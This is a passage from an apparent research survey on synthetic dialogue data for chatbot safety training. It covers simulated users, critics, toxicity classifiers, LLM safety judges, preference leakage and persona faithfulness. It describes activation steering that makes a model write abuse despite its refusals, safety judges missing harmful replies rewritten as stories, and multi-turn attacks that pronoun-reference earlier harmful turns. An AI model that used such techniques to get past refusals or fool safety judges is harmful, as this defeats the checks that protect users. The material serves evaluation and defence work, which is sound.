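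*ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are not in the table, also hesitated to write explicitly toxic text, even when researchers used prompts designed to elicit it. A model that accepts a hostile role may also play it badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested characters ranging from moral paragons to villains and found that portrayals became less convincing as the characters became less moral. Models struggled most with deceit and manipulation, and often substituted crude aggression. A student model trained on such dialogue might learn to handle open aggression but fail to recognize gradual manipulation.

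Model-generated insults can be repetitive. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) compared human-written toxic text with text from several models. The human data contained 390 different insults. Qwen3 32B used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data. Counting distinct insults and the most frequent phrases is a quick way to check a synthetic corpus for such repetition, but it won't detect scenes that recur in different words.

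*ConVAWG* (2026), a project on violence against women and girls, works around model refusals by generating the dialogue first and adding the abuse afterwards. A model rewrites only some of the perpetrator's messages that contain threats, accusations or other escalation. To make this model write abusively, the researchers measure how its internal activity differs between toxic and clean texts, then add that difference to its activity as it writes. They add more for more serious events, so the abuse escalates with the story. This fits real abuse better than making every line equally toxic.

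*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used role-play with simulated participants who had set levels of expertise and resistance to persuasion. Because no real person would read the messages, the researchers could instruct the other model to behave more adversarially than was acceptable in a human study.

### Users who are too polite

Models are also poor at imitating ordinary users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained polite language such as "please", "thank you" or an apology, compared with 19.9% of human turns. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that real users are more direct and emotional than simulated ones, particularly about failed deliveries and bad service.

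Simulated users can also be too thorough. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) found that a standard simulated user wrote 54.6 words per turn, while people wrote 9.2. *Lost in Simulation* found similar turn lengths for both, so wordiness depends on the set-up. *TRACER* (2026) describes simulated customers who supply too much information at once and almost never make typos or leave sentences unfinished.

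Simulated users tend to be easier for a chatbot to serve than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents handling customer-service tasks succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered the information the agent needed and tolerated its mistakes. A chatbot trained on conversations with such users would get little practice with impatient customers.

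Developers usually simulate users by prompting a model trained to be a helpful assistant, which can slip back into that role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer. Prompted models also rarely recognised when a conversation should end, and larger ones were not consistently better.

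Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of a conversation. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat, and the model was trained to write each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when to end the conversation. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed in role 94% of the time, and its opening messages were about as varied as those of real users.

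When UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, a GPT-4o assistant's score on mathematics and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to greater realism, but a confusing user would also lower the score, and they had no human users do the same tasks for comparison. In 44% of cases, UserLM added demands that were not in its instructions. Naous and colleagues also warn that UserLM may be more prone to toxic language because its base model probably had no safety training. That could be useful to a developer who needs to simulate rude customers, as long as the assistant's replies don't become rude too.

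*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that trained simulators generally behave more like humans than prompted ones but are harder to adapt to a new kind of user. This is a disadvantage for safety data, because developers often want to simulate a particular, rare type. Better prompts give more control. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes adding a random instruction such as "Be Impatient" to each simulated user. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a varied set of generated personas cut the average turn to 11.4 words and raised the overlap with human behaviour, averaged over 19 features, from 56% to 79%. Asking simulated users to be less polite also helped somewhat in *Lost in Simulation*.

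### Critics with the generator's blind spots

If the same model generates and screens the conversations, it may approve the faults it tends to produce. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are faulty and the critic rejects no good ones. If the critic misses 20 of the faulty conversations, 2.2% of the remaining corpus is faulty (20 of 920). If it misses 70 because it fails to detect the generator's typical faults, the share is 7.2% (70 of 970).

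Jandaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their critics, which use the same model as the generator, limit the quality of Synthetic-Persona-Chat. They also say that their method cannot produce realistic low-quality conversations, with interruptions or speakers who aren't fluent. Using the conversations that the critics select as examples for the next round may make this worse.

Zhu and colleagues' results show that a critic can miss a lot when it has no real conversation for comparison. When the GPT-4o judge was given six-turn conversations from one of the two collections one at a time, it passed more than 90% of those in which GPT-4o played the user, a slightly higher share than for real conversations. When it was given each simulated conversation alongside a real one, it failed to tell them apart less than 45% of the time. Typical signs of simulation were long, well-organised messages with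 several questions in each. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave broadly similar results in smaller tests, which is evidence that GPT-4o was not simply biased towards its own writing. But all three models are assistants and may share a bias towards polished text.

The most direct way to check a critic is to have people label a sample. Kim and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether its own conversations still contained the event they started from, then compared its answers with human labels on 100 examples. They found that 97% of its "yes" answers were correct. A sample of this size can show that a critic is unreliable, but it can't rule out rare faults. If people read 100 conversations that a critic had passed and found nothing wrong, the true fault rate could still be about 3%, or 600 conversations in a corpus of 20,000.

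## Measuring safety with automatic classifiers

A corpus may contain tens of thousands of conversations, and the trained chatbot produces thousands of replies that also need checking. People can read only a few hundred conversations, so developers leave most of this work to safety classifiers and LLM judges. These tools measure different things under similar names, and some of their errors make one kind of training data look safer than it is.

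### What the common tools score

Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the usual measure of toxicity since 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identifies 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. The score reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is not three times as toxic as one that scores 0.3. Researchers usually classify a text as toxic if its score reaches a cut-off such as 0.7, but they often don't report the cut-off.

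Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective. Repeating measurements was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts, with a later version, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic and the ranking of 37 language models changed. If a developer scored a human corpus one year and a synthetic one the next, an update between the two could by itself produce a difference in scores.

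The toxicity measure in Hugging Face's evaluation library is narrower. According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the default is a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. The classifier defines hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or gender. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built it in *Learning from the Worst*, through a contest much like the one Dinan and colleagues ran. They trained the first version on 468,928 older examples. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators then wrote 41,255 messages, many of them meant to fool the latest version. The library uses the version that annotators tried to fool in the last round, so its training data includes messages from only the first three rounds. *Hatevolution* (2025) warns that training on data from such contests risks an unrealistic mix of examples.

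Under this definition, "Are you stupid?" is not hate, because it insults one person rather than a group. In principle, a chatbot could insult every customer personally and still get a perfect score, but the classifier may flag some of these insults because the older examples included general toxicity.

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one built at Meta. The researchers took prompts that people had written for Anthropic's research on harmlessness and had a Llama model write replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. The policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard classifies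 the user's messages separately from the chatbot's, so a calm reply to an abusive customer can count as safe. Developers can replace the policy with their own, and would need to for the restaurant, because none of the six categories covers ordinary rudeness.

An LLM judge applies whatever rules the developer writes, such as "stay polite and never reveal personal data". This is convenient, but two teams may measure "safety" by different rules. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Style Over Substance* that eight safety judges, one of them a simple keyword matcher, all agreed on only 55.5% of 600 replies and differed on which model was safest.

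### Polite replies that do harm

Suppose a customer asks a restaurant's chatbot where the delivery driver lives, and it answers, "Of course! He's at 12 Mill Lane. Have a lovely evening." The reply is polite, so a toxicity classifier should score it close to zero. The same classifier might well give a higher score to "Sorry, that was a stupid mistake on our part." A developer who compared two chatbots by toxicity alone could choose the one that gives out home addresses.

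Classifiers also miss harm when they score one message at a time. "Yes, you can double that" is harmless after a question about salt and dangerous after one about sleeping pills. Perspective receives no earlier messages and scores only the first 501 characters of a text. Researchers sometimes shorten the text even more. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) applied the RoBERTa classifier to replies of at most 50 tokens, or about two sentences. A reply that short can contain a slur but may end before any harmful advice begins.

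Guard models can read the whole conversation, though not all of them do it well. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several on conversations in which the risk builds gradually. It measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random risky conversation higher than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On dialogues written by people, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.695, while the even smaller Qwen3Guard reached 0.997. A detector trained entirely on synthetic conversations reached 0.919, so synthetic data can at least train a classifier to recognise risk in human dialogue.

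### False alarms on dialect and identity

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly safe texts that it passes. Both can vary with who wrote the text.

According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), Jigsaw's Perspective classifier scored "I am a man" at 0.20 and "I am a woman" at 0.42 in August 2017. Jigsaw later improved the model, but Hartmann and colleagues cite more recent studies in which it over-flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. It also missed abuse in other languages, scoring one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw never documented who labelled its training data or how, so outsiders can measure these gaps but can't explain them.

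These errors can distort a comparison between human and synthetic dialogue. Crowdworkers write in dialect, swear affectionately and mention who they are, whereas language models mostly write polished standard English. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 messages in each corpus are truly toxic and that the classifier catches 16 of them in both. If it also flags 5% of the harmless messages in the human corpus but only 1% in the synthetic one, it will flag a total of 65 messages per 1,000 in the human corpus and about 26 in the synthetic one, even though the two are equally toxic.

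### Changes of style

A change in writing style can also make a judge miss harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model replies that people had labelled, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles without changing what they said. A human annotator labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels and agreed with them almost perfectly. Four open safety judges were less consistent when the replies read like stories:

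| Judge | Unsafe replies missed, original | Unsafe replies missed, as a story | Safe replies flagged, original | Safe replies flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 replies, so a change of two points is a single reply. The increase for the HarmBench judge, from 6 missed replies to 18, is harder to attribute to chance. Rewriting the replies as bullet points made almost no difference, which suggests that the narrative style, not the rewriting itself, caused the increase.

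Certain phrases may also affect the safety ratings that language models give. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested replies with added apologies, citations or offers to help with something else, chosen because all three often accompany safe answers in training data. It concluded that language models are not robust safety evaluators. This matters for customer-service chatbots, which apologise often. If training on role-play dialogue teaches a chatbot to apologise more, its safety score could improve even if its advice stays the same.

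### Companion chats

Judges also have trouble with intimate and playful conversations. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, which users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. A human annotator labeled each conversation as one of eight kinds of harm or as "no harm". Agreement between these labels and the models' most common verdict on each conversation was 0.59 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

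In the final labels, about 48% of the conversations fell under sexual behaviour and 22% under no harm, so chance would produce agreement on roughly 30%. A kappa of 0.59, which Ren and colleagues call moderate, then corresponds to agreement on about 71% of conversations (0.30 + 0.59 × 0.70). With only one annotator, it isn't possible to tell which label was right in the other cases.

The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' predictions, and the researchers measured each model's accuracy against the revised labels. Accuracy ranged from 26% to about 86%, but these figures are probably too high because the models' predictions had influenced the labels.

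Individual models flagged between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations as unsafe. These false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary harmless chats, because the benchmark included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had already flagged.

Role-play is difficult to judge. In one harmless conversation, the user and Replika act out a scene in which a man drags the user away, and some models labelled it as physical aggression. A model that mistakes acted threats for real ones will exaggerate the harm in a role-play corpus. Subtle harm, such as manipulation, was even harder to judge. For each of the 20 models, fewer than 80% of the conversations it labelled as manipulation belonged in that category.

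### When the generator and the judge are related

Synthetic data adds another source of error, because the judge may be the model that generated the data or a closely related one. A student model trained on GPT-4o's dialogue writes somewhat like GPT-4o, and if GPT-4o then grades the student, part of the score may reflect that similarity. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect on general chat quality, not safety.

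One study of preference leakage had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, each judge would have preferred its own about 62% of the time instead of 50%.

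The effect was not universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero, at −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini showed that it depended on how closely judge and generator were related:

| Relation between judge and generator | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
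| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no safe threshold. The smallest student models showed the most leakage, which is a problem for developers who use a large teacher to train a small chatbot. Leakage also depended on the training method, and the score was 5.2% when the large models only supplied preference labels for DPO.

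The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it is biased won't help. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time. Style seems to account for much of the effect, since the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the responses to remove their style.

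It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics, and higher on subjective ones. Whether a reply reveals a home address is fairly objective, but whether it handles an insult well is subjective, so the bias is more likely to affect civility scores.

Circularity can arise even without a related model, if a developer filters and grades with the same classifier. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 conversations has 50 toxic ones, and the classifier flags 40 of them and nothing else. The developer removes those 40 and scores the rest again. The classifier now flags nothing, although 10 of the remaining 960 conversations are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop on a larger scale, in which researchers used Perspective to filter training data, label examples and grade the resulting models, so none of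 these steps caught its errors.

Switching to another classifier doesn't necessarily remove this circularity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, released for public competitions. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's copy of Meta's description of that model, lists Llama 2 and Llama 3 replies to prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data as part of the model's training data. Llama Guard 3 is therefore not an independent judge of a student model trained on Llama's replies to the same prompts.

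### Correcting an observed rate

If a developer knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, simple arithmetic can correct the rate it reports. The flagged replies consist of the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

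true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 might flag 6% of a chatbot's replies before safety training and 3% afterwards. The true rates of unsafe replies would be about 5.1% (0.04 / 0.78) and 1.3% (0.01 / 0.78), a fall of three quarters. The flagged rate falls by only half because false alarms add about 2 percentage points to both figures.

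This assumes that the classifier works equally well on both versions of the chatbot. Training may remove the crude unsafe replies and leave the subtle ones, which are harder to detect. If sensitivity falls to 0.40 after training, the trained chatbot's true rate is about 2.6% (0.01 / 0.38), twice the earlier estimate. If sensitivity falls below about 0.21, the trained chatbot gives more unsafe replies than the original, even though the classifier flags half as many.

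*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula partly because it still works when the share of good and bad answers differs between the test replies and the human-labelled sample. However, the formula needs the judge's error rates to stay the same, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where they did not. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

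Fiedler had better results with a method that starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people find 5% of a sample unsafe, while the judge flags 6% of that sample and 7% of all replies. In the simplest version, the estimate is 5% plus the one-point difference between the judge's two rates, or 6%. In the biology case, this method got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points, so it can't fully correct for a poor judge.

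A classifier's published error rates can't replace error rates measured on the replies being studied. According to the description of Llama Guard 4 hosted by NVIDIA, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe English replies in Meta's internal test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. If it flagged 6% of replies in another dataset, correcting for those error rates would put the share of unsafe replies at about −9%, which is impossible. Meta's test presumably contained more borderline cases than an ordinary chat log does.

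### Checking a safety result

To find out whether new training data made a chatbot safer, a developer should start by having people label replies from before and after the training. The labellers should see the replies in mixed order, without knowing which version produced them or how the classifier labelled them. Several people should rate each reply, because one person's view of harm may not be widely shared.

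The sample should include replies that the classifier passed, because these will include subtle failures. In the example above, people who read 1,000 passed replies from the trained chatbot would find about 3 unsafe ones if the classifier's sensitivity was still 0.80, but about 16 if it had fallen to 0.40.

The sample also has to be large. Lee and colleagues calculate that in one case about 200 labelled examples are enough to narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points. That range may be narrow enough for exam accuracy, but it is too wide to distinguish 5.1% from 1.3%. By their variance formula, 100 safe and 100 unsafe examples would give a margin of about 3.4 points either side of the 5.1%, and raising the number of safe examples to 2,000 would reduce it to about 0.9. Safe examples matter more here because nearly all replies are safe, so even a small error in the estimated specificity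 changes the result a lot.

Next, the developer should score the same replies with a second classifier that is unrelated to the generator, the filter and the first classifier. If only the judge from the generator's own family shows an improvement, a likely explanation is that the judge and generator share biases. An improvement on both classifiers is better evidence, though both could still miss the same subtly unsafe replies. The developer should record the exact version, instructions and cut-off of each tool so that others can repeat the test.

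Testers also need to try whole conversations on the chatbot. *Defensive M2S* (2026) lists suitable test sets, including SafeDialBench, which has 4,053 dialogues and seven strategies for getting around a model's refusals. Attacks in another set, CoSafe, use a word such as "it" to refer to something harmful from an earlier turn. They succeeded between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. For the restaurant, a tester might chat about the driver's kindness for several turns before asking which street he lives on.

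Finally, the developer should count how often the chatbot refuses safe requests. XSTest contains safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a restaurant could add its own, such as "Please kill my second order." If unsafe replies fall from 5% to 1% while refusals of these safe requests rise from 2% to 20%, the chatbot has mostly learned to refuse harmless requests.

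## Toxicity and consistency of the two kinds of data

Jandaghi and colleagues generated part of Synthetic-Persona-Chat from the same personas that crowdworkers had played in Persona-Chat, which allows an unusually close comparison of synthetic and human dialogue. The synthetic dialogue scored much lower on toxicity. It is less clear whether it was also more consistent, because people checked only the synthetic speakers against their personas, and the automatic measures that cover both corpora give conflicting results.

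### Toxicity in Persona-Chat and its synthetic counterpart

Jandaghi and colleagues ran Perspective on Persona-Chat and on the output of each of their three rounds of generation. They sorted the scores into bands, with "strong" meaning above 0.8 and "medium" meaning 0.2 to 0.8:

| Corpus | Strong toxicity | Medium toxicity | Strong profanity | Medium profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | 53 | 4,448 | 57 | 1,676 |
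| Synthetic, round 1 | 3 | 1,192 | 3 | 340 |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 1 | 1,096 | 1 | 345 |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 1 | 1,088 | 0 | 376 |

Every row also has about 10,900 items in a third band, below 0.2. Persona-Chat contains only 10,907 dialogues, so the bands probably overlap. The researchers may have counted a conversation once in each band that any of its messages fell into, but they don't explain the counts, so percentages would be misleading. The synthetic versions still had far fewer toxic items, with at most 3 strongly toxic ones, compared with 53 in the human corpus, and about a quarter as many medium ones.

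Jandaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the generator's built-in toxicity filter, but their pipeline's toxicity critic was also removing conversations. Nearly all of the reduction came in the first round, when the critic was already screening conversations. The researchers tested the pipeline without its quality critics and without its faithfulness critic, but they report no test without its toxicity critic, so their results can't separate the critic's effect from the generator's. To do that, they would have needed to score the first-round conversations before the critic removed any.

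Some of the difference may not reflect hostility. In the researchers' two examples of toxic Persona-Chat conversations, one speaker says "You are a silly goose" and another says "Mr. Thomas is dumb." The medium band also includes messages with inconclusive classifier scores, and people's casual teasing probably produces more of these than a model's polite small talk.

### Hostile users in training data

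These counts don't show which corpus would make a chatbot safer. Suppose a restaurant has two corpora of 1,000 chatbot conversations each. In the first, 300 customers are abusive, and the chatbot answers 297 calmly and snaps at 3. In the second, everyone is pleasant. A classifier that scores whole conversations might flag 300 in the first corpus and none in the second, but only the first contains calm answers to abuse. The developer could delete the three bad replies and keep the rest.

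Real conversations suggest that a chatbot needs such examples. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations people had with various chatbots between April and August 2023. They randomly selected 500 conversations in which OpenAI's moderation classifier had given at least one message a toxicity score of 0.25 or more. In each, they found the most toxic message and read the preceding messages to see what had prompted it.

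Users were the main source of toxicity, and chatbots rarely became toxic without prompting. Some users wrote the toxic message themselves, often at the start of the conversation. Others demanded toxic content or provoked it. One told the chatbot to act as a pirate and gave it permission to insult them. Sometimes the user only hinted. For example, one asked for names for a newsreel company covering the Battle of Midway and then for funnier ones, and the chatbot suggested "Sink the Japanese".

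Other users became abusive because they were unhappy with the chatbot, usually after it refused a request or gave a poor answer. One user swore at a chatbot that had said it didn't know how Spotify stores a file. This may be the most relevant kind of hostility for a restaurant, and a corpus can only represent it by including conversations where the chatbot disappoints the customer first. A pipeline that keeps only the smoothest conversations will tend to discard these.

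Most of the chatbots in the study were small and lightly moderated, so current products probably produce toxic replies less often. The researchers selected conversations with a classifier, so they could not measure any toxicity it missed. When they read the 500 selected conversations, they disagreed with the classifier's label in 8% of cases, either because the message was harmless or because it was toxic only in some contexts. Even if newer chatbots behave better, they will still encounter users who demand abusive replies or lose their temper.

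Anger is rare in many ordinary dialogue corpora, whether people or models wrote them. Kim and colleagues, who built the synthetic corpus SODA, ran an emotion classifier on 10,000 utterances from each of three corpora. It labelled 4.1% of the SODA utterances as anger or annoyance, compared with 5.2% for BlendedSkillTalk and 2.4% for DailyDialog, both written by people. The SODA utterances came from conversations built around emotional reactions, so the share across the whole corpus may be lower. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, whose workers set out to provoke a bot, has far more hostility, so the purpose of a corpus can matter more for safety training than whether people or models wrote it.

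### Synthetic bullies

A developer can ask a model to write hostile dialogue, but the hostility may not resemble that of real people. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers' role-played group chats about cyberbullying with chats generated by three models. Researchers had given the teenagers roles (bully, victim, or supporter of either) and a scenario, such as a shy boy inviting classmates to his ballet performance. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 40 conversations from the same scenarios. If a model refused, the researchers repeated the prompt until they had enough conversations.

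In the teenagers' chats, a toxicity classifier gave bullies' messages an average score of 0.268. Bullies' supporters averaged 0.243, victims' supporters 0.178 and victims 0.055. All three models kept the broad pattern, in which bullies were more toxic than victims, but they differed widely in how toxic the speakers were:

| Author | Toxicity compared with the teenagers | Average difference per role | Correlation with the teenagers' toxicity over time | Excerpts that people judged to be cyberbullying | Realism, out of 5 |
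|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lower | 0.155 | 0.55 | 66.7% | 4.11 |
| Grok-2 | Higher | 0.179 | −0.33 | 100% | 4.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Closest | 0.060 | 0.49 | 100% | 4.36 |
| Teenagers | – | – | – | 100% | 4.38 |

The average score across the teenagers' four roles is 0.186. GPT-4o scored lower in every role, by 0.155 on average, so its average was about 0.03. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that its safety training suppressed the abuse. In a third of the excerpts from GPT-4o's conversations, at least two of the three human judges saw no cyberbullying, although the prompt had asked for it. Grok-2's bullies swore more than four times as often as the teenagers who played bullies. Llama came closest to the teenagers overall, but it made the roles more alike, and its bullies' supporters were noticeably milder than the teenagers who played them.

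The synthetic chats also differed in how victims' supporters responded to abuse. Among the teenagers, supporters gave more orders and made more accusations than anyone else, including the bullies. About 25% of their messages were defensive or apologetic. In the synthetic chats, this share was 71% for GPT-4o, 81% for Llama and 99% for Grok-2. A student model trained on these chats would mostly learn from defensive supporters and could mistake an angry one for a bully.

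The timing of toxicity also differed. The teenagers' toxicity was high early on, peaked again around the middle and fell towards the end. GPT-4o and Llama roughly followed this pattern, while Grok-2 tended to move in the opposite direction. Customers who calm down and then flare up again are a useful test for a chatbot, and a generator that only escalates would not produce them.

There were only ten teenage conversations, so the pattern that the models failed to match may partly reflect those particular groups. The realism ratings are even weaker evidence, because nearly all were 4 or 5 and the judges agreed no more than they would by chance. The differences in toxicity are much larger, but they go in opposite directions for GPT-4o and Grok-2, so a developer can't correct for them by assuming that synthetic hostility is always too mild.

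### Faithfulness to a persona

Role-play data can also fail because a speaker contradicts the assigned persona. Jandaghi and colleagues call a conversation faithful if it makes no sentence in either persona less probable. In one of their unfaithful examples, a speaker's persona includes "I like sports" and a sentence naming the Raptors, a basketball team, as the speaker's favourite, yet the speaker says, "I don't like sports, but I like the raptors." Suppose a model would assign a 50% probability to a random person's liking sports and 1% to the Raptors being their favourite team. After reading the conversation, it might assign 5% to liking sports and 60% to the Raptors. The sentence about the team has become more probable, but the one about sports has become less probable, which is enough to make the whole conversation unfaithful.

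The researchers did not report these probabilities for their corpus. Instead, they had people read a conversation and choose, from a list of eight statements about a speaker, the ones they could infer from it. Four statements came from the speaker's real persona and four were false, including some that contradicted the persona. The faithfulness score, which is the share of chosen statements that were real, was 78.5% after the first round, 80.5% after the second and 76.6% after the third. Random choices would score about 50%, so these scores are not the percentage of conversations that were faithful.

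Removing the faithfulness critic in the first round lowered the score from 78.5% to 66.1%, which is good evidence that the critic helped. Removing it also reduced the share of real statements that people recognised from 36.4% to 23.1%. Even with the critic, readers could infer only about a third of a speaker's persona from the conversation.

Jandaghi and colleagues report no human-judged faithfulness score for Persona-Chat, so we can't tell whether 76.6% is better or worse than the score for human-written conversations. Crowdworkers could also forget or ignore their personas, and a reader could misunderstand a faithful conversation.

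Language models acting as judges scored the synthetic corpus much higher than the human one. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, one judge gave Persona-Chat 1.75 and Synthetic-Persona-Chat 2.96. But removing the faithfulness critic barely changed this judge's score, which was 2.87 without the critic and 2.88 with it, even though people could detect the difference. The judge was probably responding to something else, such as fluent writing. Another judge gave Persona-Chat 3.5 out of 100 for consistency and the synthetic corpus 64.3, but 3.5 seems too low for ordinary conversations between people.

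In another test, a program used a speaker's messages to pick out that speaker's real persona sentences from a list that also contained 25 sentences from other people's personas. Its F-scores for the two speakers were 0.505 and 0.456 on Persona-Chat, and slightly higher on the synthetic conversations, at 0.574 and 0.494.

*Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with a harder test, in which a search program was given a persona and had to find the matching speaker's conversation among as many as 1,000 others. The program did consistently worse on Synthetic-Persona-Chat than on Persona-Chat when both used the same personas, even though the synthetic conversations were longer (27.6 messages on average, compared with 15.6).

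The two results may be compatible. If a synthetic speaker says "I love music", a program can easily choose that sentence over one about dentistry. But if hundreds of other synthetic speakers also love music, the remark won't help the program find the right conversation. This explanation would fit the islander in the earlier example, who talked about grilling fish and never mentioned cannibalism.

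Bao and colleagues also had eight newer open models write conversations for the Persona-Chat personas. They scored each corpus by its similarity to Persona-Chat, with 1 as a perfect match, so a corpus loses points for making personas too obvious as well as for hiding them:

| Corpus | Personas as recoverable as in human dialogue | Speakers' styles as distinct | Flow as natural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
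| Qwen3 30B | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.962 | 0.951 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 | 0.877 | 0.959 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.840 | 0.919 | 0.932 | 0.897 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat, human personas | 0.811 | 0.955 | 0.904 | 0.890 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat, new personas | 0.837 | 0.953 | 0.874 | 0.888 |

The two versions of Synthetic-Persona-Chat had the lowest averages of all ten synthetic corpora. Much of the difference from human dialogue therefore seems to come from a 2023 generator and pipeline rather than from the data being synthetic. Newer models came closer to Persona-Chat without critics, although larger models were not always better. Gemma 3 4B had a higher average than Gemma 3 27B.

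These scores don't show which corpus contains more contradictions. Bao and colleagues counted utterances that contradicted the persona, but this count makes up only 12.6% of the naturalness score, and they don't report it separately. Persona-Chat is also an imperfect reference point. Its workers often copied words straight from their personas, which makes the right conversation easier to find but doesn't make the speaker more believable.

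### Realism, predictability and variety

In another test, Jandaghi and colleagues showed people a Persona-Chat conversation beside a synthetic one for each of 200 pairs of personas and asked which a computer had written. The synthetic conversation lost if people chose it alone, while answers of "both" or "neither" counted as ties. It lost 17.2% of the time after the first round, 18.5% after the second and 8.8% after the third. Conversations from a much larger model, with 540 billion parameters, lost 11.5% of the time after a single round, so repeated selection may partly make up for a smaller generator.

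The final figure is less reliable than it looks. Only 11 people took part in the third-round test, compared with 50 in the first, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.22, down from 0.41. They mistook the human conversation for the synthetic one 35.2% of the time, four times as often as they correctly identified the synthetic one. If they had seen no difference and guessed, they would have made both choices about equally often. They apparently noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps because they expected a computer to make the mistakes and abrupt remarks that people make.

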